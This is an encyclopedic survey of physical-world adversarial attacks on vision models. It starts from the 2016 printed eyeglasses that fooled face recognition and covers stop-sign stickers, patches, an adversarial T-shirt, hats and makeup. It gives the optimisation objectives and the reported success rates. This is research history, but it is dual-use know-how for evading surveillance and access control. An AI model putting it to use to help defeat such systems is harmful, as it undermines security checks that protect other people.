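# The influence of Lujo Bauer's adversarial eyeglasses on physical-world adversarial attack research

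## What did the 2016 eyeglasses experiment show?

Face-recognition software identifies people from photographs of their faces, for surveillance and for access control such as unlocking a phone. *Accessorize to a Crime*, published in October 2016, described eyeglass frames with a printed colour pattern that made such software misidentify the wearer. Mahmood Sharif, the lead author, worked with Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer at Carnegie Mellon University and with Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina. The frames cost about $0.22 to print. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts the attack among the first feasible physical-world attacks on machine learning.

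### Adversarial examples on screen and on paper

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The alteration is called a *perturbation*. Such attacks predate deep learning. NIST traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started with an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel a valid colour value. Neural networks are differentiable, so one can compute how the output would shift if any given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An optimisation routine can use this to find many tiny changes that together produce the wrong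 label. In one demonstration, a network labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. Many altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately on other data. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

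Szegedy and colleagues could edit every pixel before the network received it, but a person in front of a camera controls only their own appearance, and printing, lighting, pose and distance all affect the image the network receives. Sharif and colleagues first let a perturbation cover the whole face in digital photographs. Every attempt succeeded, and the average pixel on the face changed by only 1.7 units of intensity. They then found that printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. This error is about thirteen times the size of the perturbation, so a pattern this subtle would probably be lost. It would also be hard to tint a real face so precisely.

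That is an inference from two measurements, because the eyeglasses experiment did not test a printed whole-face perturbation. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran a more direct test on ordinary pictures of objects. They printed altered images, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier, with no adjustment for the camera. With a coarse perturbation of up to 16 intensity levels out of 255, the classifier got 36.4% of the photographed images right, against 79.8% for photographs of the unaltered images. Finer perturbations were less effective. With a limit of 2 levels, close to the average change on the faces, photographing undid between 61% and 82% of the attacks, depending on the method. Coarse perturbations can therefore survive printing and photographing without being adjusted for it, but subtle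 ones usually need that adjustment.

Both the eyeglasses team and Kurakin's group deserve credit for bringing adversarial examples into the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues write that the eyeglasses paper appeared publicly after theirs but was submitted to a conference earlier. They also write that their attack changes every pixel slightly, while the frames change a few pixels a lot, and that they did not try to make their images survive printing.

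### A wearable attack that nobody notices

Sharif and colleagues wanted an attack that was both *physically realizable* and inconspicuous. In a physically realizable attack, the attacker changes an object that the camera photographs, without altering the digital image itself. To be inconspicuous, the attack had to look normal to a guard at the door or a person watching the camera feed. Glasses suit both aims because people wear them anyway, and a wearer whom the system fails to recognise can plausibly blame chance.

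Others had already attacked face software with things that people could wear, though with little concern for whether bystanders would notice. Harvey's *CV Dazzle*, which began as a master's thesis in 2010, used deliberately bold makeup and hairstyles to hide faces from the Viola-Jones algorithm, then the usual way to find faces in pictures. Sharif and colleagues describe the method as manual observation of the algorithm, but Harvey says the first designs were guided by a genetic algorithm, which searches by breeding and selecting candidate solutions. Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen built a glasses-like "privacy visor" that shone near-infrared light into the camera. People can't see the light, but Sharif and colleagues considered the device neither inconspicuous nor deniable.

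Both of these projects targeted a *detector*, which must first find the object in a whole scene. The printed frames targeted a *classifier*, which labels an image that other software has already cropped. In face recognition, the labels are people's names, and an attacker has two possible goals. *Dodging* means being recognised as anyone other than oneself, and *impersonation* means being recognised as a specific other person, which is usually harder.

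In the 2016 paper's threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do, the attacker acts after training has finished, cannot tamper with the training data, and can change only what the camera photographs. But the main experiments were *white-box*, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

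### How the authors designed the pattern

In the 2019 lecture *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer presents the design as Szegedy and colleagues' attack with four changes: the pattern stays on the glasses, its colours vary smoothly, a printer can reproduce them, and the pattern works for more than one pose.

Given a photograph, the network outputs a probability for each person it can recognise. The attack uses a loss, a number that is low when the network gives a chosen person a high probability. An attacker who wants to pass as a target looks for the perturbation that minimises the loss for that target, while one who only wants to dodge recognition looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss for their own identity. Both use gradient descent, which starts from frames in one solid colour, computes which small colour changes would improve the result, applies them and repeats, up to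 300 times.

Photographs of the same face almost always differ, so a pattern tuned to one may fail on another. The researchers therefore added up the loss over a set of photographs of the wearer and looked for one pattern that would work on all of them. They confined the changes to a frame shape covering about 6.5% of the image, or roughly 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels. Because glasses slip on the nose, the program also randomly moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step, to favour patterns that tolerate small movements.

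Smoothness comes from a term called *total variation* (TV), which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. The authors took it from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, who used it to keep reconstructed images natural-looking. For a perturbation with pixel values r at positions (i, j),

$$TV(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

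A uniform patch has a total variation (TV) of 0. A pixel that differs from one neighbour by 0.3 and from the other by 0.4 adds 0.5. Keeping TV low makes the frames look less like static. It also helps in practice, because cameras do not accurately capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels.

The fourth change deals with colour. Printers reproduce only part of the range that a screen can show, so Sharif and colleagues defined a *non-printability score* (NPS), a penalty that is high when a pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. If P is the set of printable colours, a pixel with colour q scores

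$$NPS(q)=\prod_{p\in P}|q-p|$$

and the score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. Because the distances are multiplied together, one close match is enough to bring the product near zero. Suppose that a printer could produce only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A pixel of 0.2 scores 0 × 0.6 = 0, and one of 0.25, which is almost printable, scores 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.03. Gradient descent then has a reason to push the 0.5 pixel towards one of the two available greys.

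To find P for their printer, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette of colours spread evenly over the colour space, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. They also recorded how the printer distorted colours and corrected for this when printing the frames. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) still compute the score as originally defined so that readers can compare their results with other studies. They describe the 2016 palette as a fixed reference rather than a measurement of the printer, which does not match the procedure that Sharif and colleagues reported.

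Put together, the problem for an attacker who wants to impersonate target t is

$$\underset{r}{\arg\min}\;\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x+r),\,c_t\big)+\kappa_1\,TV(r)+\kappa_2\,NPS(r)\Big)$$

where c<sub>t</sub> is the target's class and the constants κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> set how much smoothness and printability count against deception. For dodging, the negative of the loss for the wearer's own class replaces the first term. The authors used 0.15 and 0.25 for the two constants. A full run could take more than four hours on a laptop, and they did not search widely for better values.

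### What happened when people wore the frames

Dodging can be tested fairly only on a network that already recognises the wearer, so the authors adapted a published network that could recognise 2,622 celebrities. They kept its first 37 layers and trained new final layers on about 40 photographs per person. They made two networks this way. The first distinguished ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities. The second distinguished 143 people, made up of 140 celebrities and the three authors who would wear the frames, Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer. Reiter was too far away to take part. The networks correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75% of test photographs, respectively.

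Each wearer posed for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. The photographs from the first session, taken without the frames, formed the set X. In the other four sessions, the wearer tried dodging and impersonation against each network, with a random target for each impersonation. The *success rate* below is the share of photographs in which the attack achieved its goal. Without the frames, the networks identified all three people correctly in every photograph.

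| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 people | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Sharif (larger frames) | 10 people | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
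| Sharif | 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows results when the system accepts a match only if its probability exceeds a threshold, a rule that real operators often use. The threshold was 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the larger one, and at these values each network still accepted about 92% of genuine matches. The rule roughly halved Bauer's success as Jovovich but did not affect the impersonations of Malkovich and Daly.

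Dodging worked for everyone, but success at impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The authors suggest that some targets are hard for some people to impersonate. They also point out that a success rate of one in six may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. That holds only if the system has no confidence threshold, because the success rates of both weak impersonations fell to zero when one was applied.

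These figures come from only six impersonations. The photographs in each session show one person in one pair of frames in one room, so a 100% success rate in a session is weak evidence about other wearers or targets. In the digital experiments, which confined the perturbation to the frames but involved no printing, impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the same two networks and in 91.67% of attempts on the original celebrity network. The people and targets differed between the digital and physical experiments, so the comparison is loose, but printing and wearing the frames probably explain some of the lower physical success rate.

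With frames of the normal size, no photograph from Sharif's dodging session misled the ten-person network. Sharif was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the authors conjecture that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. If so, any glasses-based disguise would push its answer back towards the right name. Frames covering 10% of the image raised the dodging success rate to 80% but were easier to notice. Sharif also needed the larger frames for his attempt to impersonate Clive Owen.

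### Tests that stayed on the computer

The paper contains two further experiments that readers can easily confuse with the worn frames. Neither involved a physical object.

One experiment was a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that customers train with their own photographs. The researchers trained it on the same ten people as their smaller network and drew glasses onto digital images. They tried four pairs of source and target, three times each, and every attempt succeeded, with an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair. Since the service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, they concluded that limits on queries would not always stop such an attack. The result shows that an attacker can succeed without access to the network's internals, but not that printed frames would have fooled Face++ through a camera. Ten people is also a very small number for a commercial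 system to tell apart.

The other experiment tried to stop the Viola-Jones face detector, which Harvey had also targeted, from finding a face at all. By altering pixels on the face, the researchers succeeded with 19 of 20 digital photographs, but the changes were large enough to see, averaging 16.06 per pixel. When they added accessories such as a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat to the pictures before altering the pixels, all 20 faces escaped detection and the average change fell to 3.01. They left physical tests for later. They called Viola-Jones by far the dominant face detector in practice, but Harvey says it gradually disappeared from security systems between 2013 and 2016, so the finding may not have stayed relevant for long.

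### Limits that the authors stated

Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that their setting was controlled. They took all the photographs in a room without exterior windows to avoid extreme changes in light. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. The researchers considered these conditions realistic for access control inside a building. They wrote that a street camera would be harder to fool because the attacker might be unable to control the light or the distance.

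Inconspicuousness was one of the experiment's two aims, and it has the weakest evidence. The researchers argued that smooth colours and an ordinary frame shape should arouse little suspicion, but they showed the glasses to no independent observers and acknowledged that only a study with human subjects could establish this. Their follow-up paper, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), says that the earlier work had only "conjectured that attacks could be made inconspicuous" and had tested robustness only to minor changes in viewing angle. In a 2019 lecture, Bauer gave the first attempt a tick for working through a physical object, but question marks for lighting and camera position and for whether an onlooker would notice.

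## What did attacks with road-sign stickers, patches and clothing take from the eyeglasses?

Between 2017 and 2020, other groups attacked image-recognition networks with stickers on road signs, 3D-printed objects, patches, sheets of cardboard and a T-shirt. They all cited Sharif and colleagues, but a citation alone doesn't show influence. The evidence is good where a group reused a formula and credited it, or named a limitation of the eyeglasses and set out to overcome it. A resemblance proves little if the group may have reached the idea on its own.

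### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) took the non-printability score (NPS), by name, from the 2016 eyeglasses paper to deal with printing errors. They wrote that the eyeglasses had worked in relatively stable conditions, with little variation in pose, distance, angle or lighting. To go further, they chose road signs, which a car's camera sees from constantly changing positions. Signs also matter for safety, and someone who cannot get into a car's computer can still put stickers on a sign.

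Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\;\lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+NPS+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here y* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and the loss J is low when the classifier f gives that label. E is an average over many views of the sign. The mask M<sub>x</sub> is a grid with ones where the stickers may go and zeros elsewhere, and T<sub>i</sub> shifts and rotates the stickers together with the sign in each view. The constant λ sets how strongly the method penalises large changes.

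| Part of the objective | Eyeglasses | Road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the classifier | Loss summed over photographs of the wearer | Loss averaged over photographs from varied distances and angles, and over computer-altered versions |
| Where the pattern may go | A frame shape | A mask shaped like graffiti |
| Changes in position | Random shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to four degrees | The pattern moves with the sign in each view |
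| Appearance | TV, for smoothness | No TV, but a penalty on the size of the perturbation |
| Printing | NPS summed over pixels, with a weight of 0.25 | NPS summed over unique colours, with no weight of its own |

Summing over unique colours counts each colour once, however much of the sign it covers. With the two printable greys from the earlier example, a thousand pixels with a value of 0.5 would add 90 to the 2016 score but only 0.09 to the road-sign version. The gap narrows when almost every pixel has a slightly different colour, because the pattern then has about as many unique colours as pixels.

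The mask resembles the frame shape, and both attacks depend on something people tend to overlook. But Eykholt and colleagues do not credit the eyeglasses for either, so the case for influence is weaker here than for NPS. To decide where to put the stickers, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They used the resulting changes to find sensitive regions, then placed the mask over them and computed the pattern again.

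The researchers built two classifiers for the tests. The first distinguished 17 common US road signs. The second used a German dataset in which they had replaced the stop signs with US ones. In the laboratory, they photographed a stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier had correctly labelled a clean sign from the same position.

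Black and white stickers made the first classifier label the stop sign as a 45 speed-limit sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the drive-by frames. Similar stickers made the second classifier label it as an 80 speed-limit sign in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. A design that imitated graffiti of the words "love" and "hate" worked on the first classifier in only 66.67% of laboratory images.

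These rates show that a printed pattern can still work under far larger changes of view than those tested with the eyeglasses. But the first classifier never gave the wrong label a probability above 0.79 in the laboratory images, so a threshold of 0.85, like the one used for the smaller eyeglasses network, would have rejected all 15. On the second classifier, the same threshold would have accepted 10 of the 15.

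The researchers also cropped every image by hand. When they cropped partly at random, the first classifier gave the chosen wrong label for 70% of images on average and the second for 60%, although they still mislabeled the stop sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. The paper does not address detectors, which Lu and colleagues had reported to be resistant to altered signs.

### Designing for every angle at once

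Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, approached changing views more generally. Their method, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), starts with a list of random changes that might happen between the attacker's design and the image that reaches the classifier, such as rotation, a change of distance or camera noise. At each step of the optimisation, the program samples some of these changes, applies them to the current design and adjusts the design to work better on average. Formally, it solves

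$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

where x is the original, x′ the altered version, t a random change drawn from the collection T, and y<sub>t</sub> the target label. The function d measures how different the two versions look after the change, so the second term keeps the alteration small.

The change t can also be a 3D rendering, where x is the colour pattern on an object's surface and t produces a picture of the object from a random angle in random light. Athalye and colleagues used this to 3D-print a turtle that a standard classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken while walking around it. The classifier labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. In simulation, the average success rate across 200 pairs of objects and targets was 83.4%.

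Nothing in Athalye and colleagues' paper indicates that EOT grew out of the eyeglasses. They write that the 2016 algorithm "solves a different problem", because it finds one pattern for many portraits taken head-on from a single viewpoint. They leave out the small random shifts and rotations that Sharif and colleagues applied to the frames at every step, which amount to a narrow version of the same technique. EOT used a much wider range of random changes, which for the printed turtle included any rotation and could halve or double the brightness.

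Athalye and colleagues compared their solution to printing errors directly with the 2016 correction for one printer's colours. EOT instead includes random colour errors among the changes that the pattern must withstand, so it can work with a printer whose colours vary from one print to the next, as those of the group's 3D printer did. A pattern that must withstand more variation generally needs a larger perturbation, and the researchers expected that a more detailed model of the printer's colours would have allowed a subtler one.

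The road-sign and turtle groups worked at the same time and disagreed about how to represent the physical world. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulated changes may miss real physical effects, so they included photographs of real signs, much as the eyeglasses team had used photographs of the wearer. Athalye and colleagues replied that collecting and preparing many photographs for each attack can be expensive or impossible, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to 3D objects. Their turtle shows that simulation alone can be enough, although they tested only two printed objects.

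### A patch for any scene

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a variant of EOT, which they credit, to design a printed sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object, such as a toaster, in almost any scene. This kind of *adversarial patch* has to work on photographs of anything, whereas the eyeglasses pattern had to work on many photographs of one person.

The patch p replaces part of the picture. During the optimisation, the program takes a random photograph x, inserts the patch at a random location l with a random rotation and size t, and adjusts the patch to make the target label ŷ more probable:

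$$\hat{p}=\underset{p}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T,\,l\sim L}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t)\big)\Big]$$

A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph with the patch in place. Brown and colleagues think the attack works because these classifiers must give one label to a picture that may contain several things. The network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker beside the banana, its label changed to toaster, with 99% confidence.

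Brown and colleagues point out that the eyeglasses were custom-made for the attacker's face and designed for a fixed orientation. Their patch removes both restrictions, and anyone could download and print it. Most earlier research had concentrated on small or imperceptible changes, and their broader aim was to find out what an attacker could do without that limit. Unlike the eyeglasses, the patch did not have to look normal to a bystander. They argued that many systems run without a person checking every input, and that people who notice a patch may take it for art. They also made versions disguised as a tie-dye pattern, which kept much of their effect.

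There is less physical evidence than for the road signs because the paper reports no success rate for the printed patch. The researchers tried it on a third-party phone app they had not designed it for, and it had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. Unlike Sharif and colleagues, they had not optimised the patch for printability, which they note might explain the weaker result. They did not print a second version with that constraint, so this explanation is untested.

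*PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper about defending classifiers against patches, credits Brown and colleagues with introducing the patch attack. The eyeglass frames, which appeared in 2016, were also a visible printed pattern confined to one region. Brown and colleagues' 2017 patch was new in that a single pattern worked across unrelated scenes.

### Cardboard that hides a person

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used NPS and TV and credited both to Sharif and colleagues. They designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body to avoid detection. Sharif and colleagues had also tried to hide faces from a detector, but only in digital images. Thys and colleagues did not mention that experiment and named attacks on stop-sign detectors as their predecessors. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, size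 and pose vary and a patch has no fixed place on the body.

The target was YOLOv2, a detector that proposes boxes around possible objects. For each box it outputs an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object at all, and a score for each class, such as "person". The attack minimises

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

where L<sub>obj</sub> is the highest objectness score in the image, and α and β are weights that the researchers chose by experiment. The smoothness term L<sub>tv</sub> is the 2016 formula unchanged. The printing term is different:

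$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p_{patch}\in P}\;\min_{c_{print}\in C}\lvert p_{patch}-c_{print}\rvert$$

For each pixel in the patch P, this formula takes the distance to the nearest colour in the printable set C instead of multiplying the distances to all the colours. In the two-grey example, the pixel of 0.5 now scores 0.3 instead of 0.09. The difference grows with the number of colours. If a pixel lies at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours, the new formula gives 0.5, while the original gives about one billionth. The original penalty therefore almost disappears even though the printer cannot match the colour. Thys and colleagues do not explain the change, but avoiding this problem may be a practical reason for it.

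To train the patch, the researchers ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians and placed the patch at the same relative position in every box that contained a person. They randomly varied its size, brightness and contrast, added noise, and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. Recall, the share of people that the detector still found, fell to 26.46% with the best patch and 87.14% with a patch of random noise. A patch that lowered only the score for "person" was much less effective than the best patch, leaving recall at 77.58%. Recall without a patch was 100% by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own results on the clean images as the correct answers.

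All these figures come from digitally inserted patches. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch, but they report only that it seemed to work quite well and that its position mattered. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### A T-shirt that wrinkles

Glass frames, stop signs and cardboard all keep their shape. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, named this as a limitation of earlier attacks and designed a pattern for cloth. They needed a model of how a shirt deforms as its wearer moves. To get one, they printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people walking in it, and recorded where the corners of the squares moved between frames. They then used a *thin plate spline*, a formula that turns the movements of a few known points into a smooth displacement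 for every pixel. The displacement in one direction of a pixel p at coordinates (φ, ψ) is

$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\varphi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\lVert \hat{p}_i-p\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The first three terms describe simple shifts, stretches and slants. The sum adds the bending, which depends on the pixel's distance from each checkerboard corner p̂<sub>i</sub>. During the optimisation, the program applied these deformations to the pattern along with the usual changes in size, rotation and light, so the method extends EOT.

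Xu and colleagues rejected the non-printability score (NPS) because they found it hard to choose a suitable weight for it and because it is not smooth, which makes gradient-based optimisation harder. Instead, they printed 960 colours on a T-shirt, fitted a formula that predicts how each digital colour will look on the cloth, and used it during the optimisation. Sharif and colleagues had applied their colour correction only when printing the finished frames. Xu and colleagues kept the total variation (TV) term, citing a 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues as its source.

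They tested the shirt on videos of two or three people walking, one of whom wore it. For comparison, they retrained the patch by Thys and colleagues on the same videos, adjusted it to the same size and printed it on a shirt. The table gives success rates against YOLOv2.

| Pattern on the shirt | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Physical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
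| Xu and colleagues, without the cloth model | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| Xu and colleagues, with the cloth model | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |

Modelling the cloth raised the average physical success rate by 20 percentage points. The drop from 64% indoors to 47% outdoors fits the researchers' explanation that lighting and other conditions vary more outside. A shirt designed for Faster R-CNN succeeded against that detector in 61% of digital frames and 47% of physical ones. A shirt designed for one detector succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of digital frames.

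The shirt worked well up to about four metres from the camera and 20 degrees off centre. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern was out of sight and success fell sharply. Beyond seven metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, the success rate was 32%. The average was 57%, so YOLOv2 still detected the wearer in 43% of frames. If a system raises an alarm after a single detection, someone who stayed in view for several seconds would probably trigger it.

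### The formulas and the citation count in 2026

NPS remained in use after the T-shirt, and Shrestha and colleagues still computed it for comparison in 2026. It is therefore still at least a common measure, even though other researchers have changed the formula or replaced it with a model of the printer.

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had recorded 1,037 citations of the eyeglasses paper by April 2026. This total counts every citation equally, including those by Eykholt and colleagues, who adopted NPS, and Xu and colleagues, who cited the paper to explain why they had not used NPS.

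## How did attacks on face recognition, and defences against them, develop afterwards?

The same four researchers returned to the questions the 2016 experiment had left open about onlookers, lighting and head movement. Their follow-up first appeared online at the end of 2017 and was published in a journal in June 2019. Other groups attacked face recognition with hats, makeup and light instead of glasses, while researchers working on defences began to test their defences against the eyeglasses.

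### Learning what glasses look like

The 2016 method relied mainly on smooth colours to make the frames look normal. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) report that they could not find a formula for "inconspicuous". They tried adjusting solid colours gradually and generating symmetrical patterns, with little success, so they had a neural network learn from pictures of real glasses.

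Their method builds on the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. A generator G turns random numbers z into a picture, here the colour pattern of a frame. A discriminator D sees both real and generated patterns and estimates whether each one is real. As D gets better at spotting fakes, G has to produce more convincing ones. Sharif and colleagues added the face recogniser as a third network, which stays fixed, and trained G to fool both of the others:

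$$\min_G\;\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\;-\;\kappa\sum_{z}\mathrm{Loss}_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

The first term is low when D classifies the pattern as real. Loss<sub>F</sub> is high when the recogniser misclassifies photograph x with the frames added. For dodging, it is the total probability that the recogniser gives to everyone else, minus the probability it gives to the wearer. If the wearer gets 0.1 and the others share 0.9, Loss<sub>F</sub> is 0.8. The constant κ balances realism and deception. In practice, the researchers gave realism a quarter of the weight in each update and deception three quarters.

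To train the generator, they collected 26,520 images from web searches, kept the 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background, and transferred the colours and textures to a single frame shape. They replaced each colour with the nearest one their printer could reproduce, so the generator learned from printable patterns and the objective no longer needed the non-printability score (NPS).

### How the new frames compared with the old

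Sharif, Bauer and Bhagavatula again wore the frames, this time moving their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. They tested the frames on four networks, two built on a large network called VGG and two on the much smaller OpenFace. In each pair, one network distinguished 10 people and the other 143. For comparison, they repeated the tests with the 2016 method.

| Measure | 2016 method | Generator |
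|---|---|---|
| Dodging, average share of video frames | 67% | 97% |
| Impersonation, average share of video frames | 31% | 68% |
| Printed patterns that people judged to be real | 34% | 45% |

Almost all of the gain in dodging came from one wearer, Sharif, whose average rose from 9% with the old method to 95% with the generator. The average for the other two rose from 95% to 99%. Sharif was also the wearer for whom normal-sized frames had failed in 2016. The impersonation comparison probably favours the generator, because the old method's results are for the same final targets, which were reached by replacing failures. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random, and they went through 22 targets to get the 12 results behind the average.

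The last row of the table comes from an online study with 301 people in the United States. Each saw 15 patterns from real glasses and 15 from attacks, all on the same frame shape, and labelled each as real or computer-generated. They judged 61% of the real patterns real. They judged the 2016 patterns real much less often, so the first paper's assumption that smooth colours would make the frames inconspicuous looks doubtful. The generator's patterns were still less convincing than real ones on average, but participants judged the best 14% of its printed designs real at least 60% of the time, a rate that half of the real designs reached.

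The participants knew some patterns came from an algorithm, which probably made them more suspicious than a guard would be. But they saw flat pictures of frames, not people wearing them, so the study can compare designs but can't measure how often a passer-by would notice a wearer.

### Head angle, lighting and shared frames

To prepare the frames for movement, the researchers photographed each wearer in 3D-printed glasses marked with green dots, which showed how the frames shifted and tilted with the head. They then fitted a statistical model to the results. Against the VGG networks, each degree that the head turned sideways or tilted up or down multiplied the odds of success by 0.94. At 10 degrees, the odds are a little over half as high as they are head-on, so an attack that works 90% of the time head-on (odds of 9 to 1) would still work about 83% of the time. Bauer's lecture slides apply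 the multiplier to the success rate itself, which would wrongly put it below 50%. Against OpenFace, tilting the head up or down helped the attacker.

To account for lighting, the team varied the brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop and modelled how the printed colours would change. Dodging then succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. According to Bauer's slides, success falls by 50% when the training leaves out changes in lighting. The paper provides only weak evidence for this. The dodging rate fell from 88% to 40% for Sharif, the only participant in that comparison, and the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

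The researchers also trained generators on many people to find frames that would work for others. According to the slides, one pair let more than half of the population dodge the 143-person VGG network, and five pairs raised the share to over 85%. The paper reports different but compatible results. Five pairs from a generator trained on only five people worked for more than half of the others, and ten pairs from generators trained on 100 people worked for 92% of the others against VGG and 94% against OpenFace. The figures for several pairs include everyone for whom at least one pair worked, so a wearer would still need to know which to choose. All of these tests used digital images, and training on 100 of the 143 people left only 43 for testing.

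### Hats, makeup and infrared light

The networks in both eyeglasses papers matched each face to a name on a fixed list. Many newer recognisers instead turn each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked one of these, the public ArcFace model, with a rectangular paper sticker on a hat. They considered eyeglass frames awkward to cut out and criticised the earlier tests for their fixed conditions. They kept the total variation (TV) term, dropped NPS because it made no difference in their experiments, and added a model of how the sticker bends around the hat.

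Ten people aged 5 to 36 tried the sticker. In most cases, it lowered the similarity between the wearer and their own reference photograph by more than 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate, because that depends on the similarity threshold an operator chooses for a match. But the similarity stayed above 0.2 for only one person, and the lowest threshold they mention is 0.328, so the other nine would probably have gone unrecognised. The sticker also worked under different lighting and head positions for the four people who tested this, though less well as the head tilted back. It was simpler to make than the glasses, but the attack was white-box, was aimed only at dodging, and was weaker against models it had not been designed for. Wearers also had to pull the hat down to their eyes, which was conspicuous.

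In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) sought an attack that people would not notice and that would work on unknown models. They trained a generator to add eye shadow to a photograph, with extra loss terms to blend it into the skin. To avoid tailoring the makeup to one model, they trained the generator against some recognisers, tested each update against another, and used both results to adjust the generator. The table shows how often the makeup achieved impersonation against a recogniser left out of the training, with the eyeglasses among the comparison methods. LFW is a public collection of face photographs from the web, many of them low quality.

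| Recogniser left out | Eyeglasses, makeup photographs | Adv-Makeup, makeup photographs | Eyeglasses, LFW | Adv-Makeup, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 8.05% | 23.25% | 2.77% | 7.59% |
| IRSE50 | 28.91% | 59.06% | 12.15% | 17.16% |
| FaceNet | 14.33% | 33.17% | 3.26% | 5.98% |
| MobileFace | 34.35% | 63.74% | 12.36% | 22.03% |

Adv-Makeup did better in every case, but on LFW it still failed in more than three quarters of attempts. The check against another recogniser added only about 0.6 to 3 percentage points over ordinary training on several models, so it accounts for little of the lead. In the physical test, 20 people wore the eye shadow as a temporary-tattoo sticker. The sticker outperformed the glasses and the hat against face-recognition services from Face++ and Microsoft, but a printed sticker is easier to control than makeup applied with a brush.

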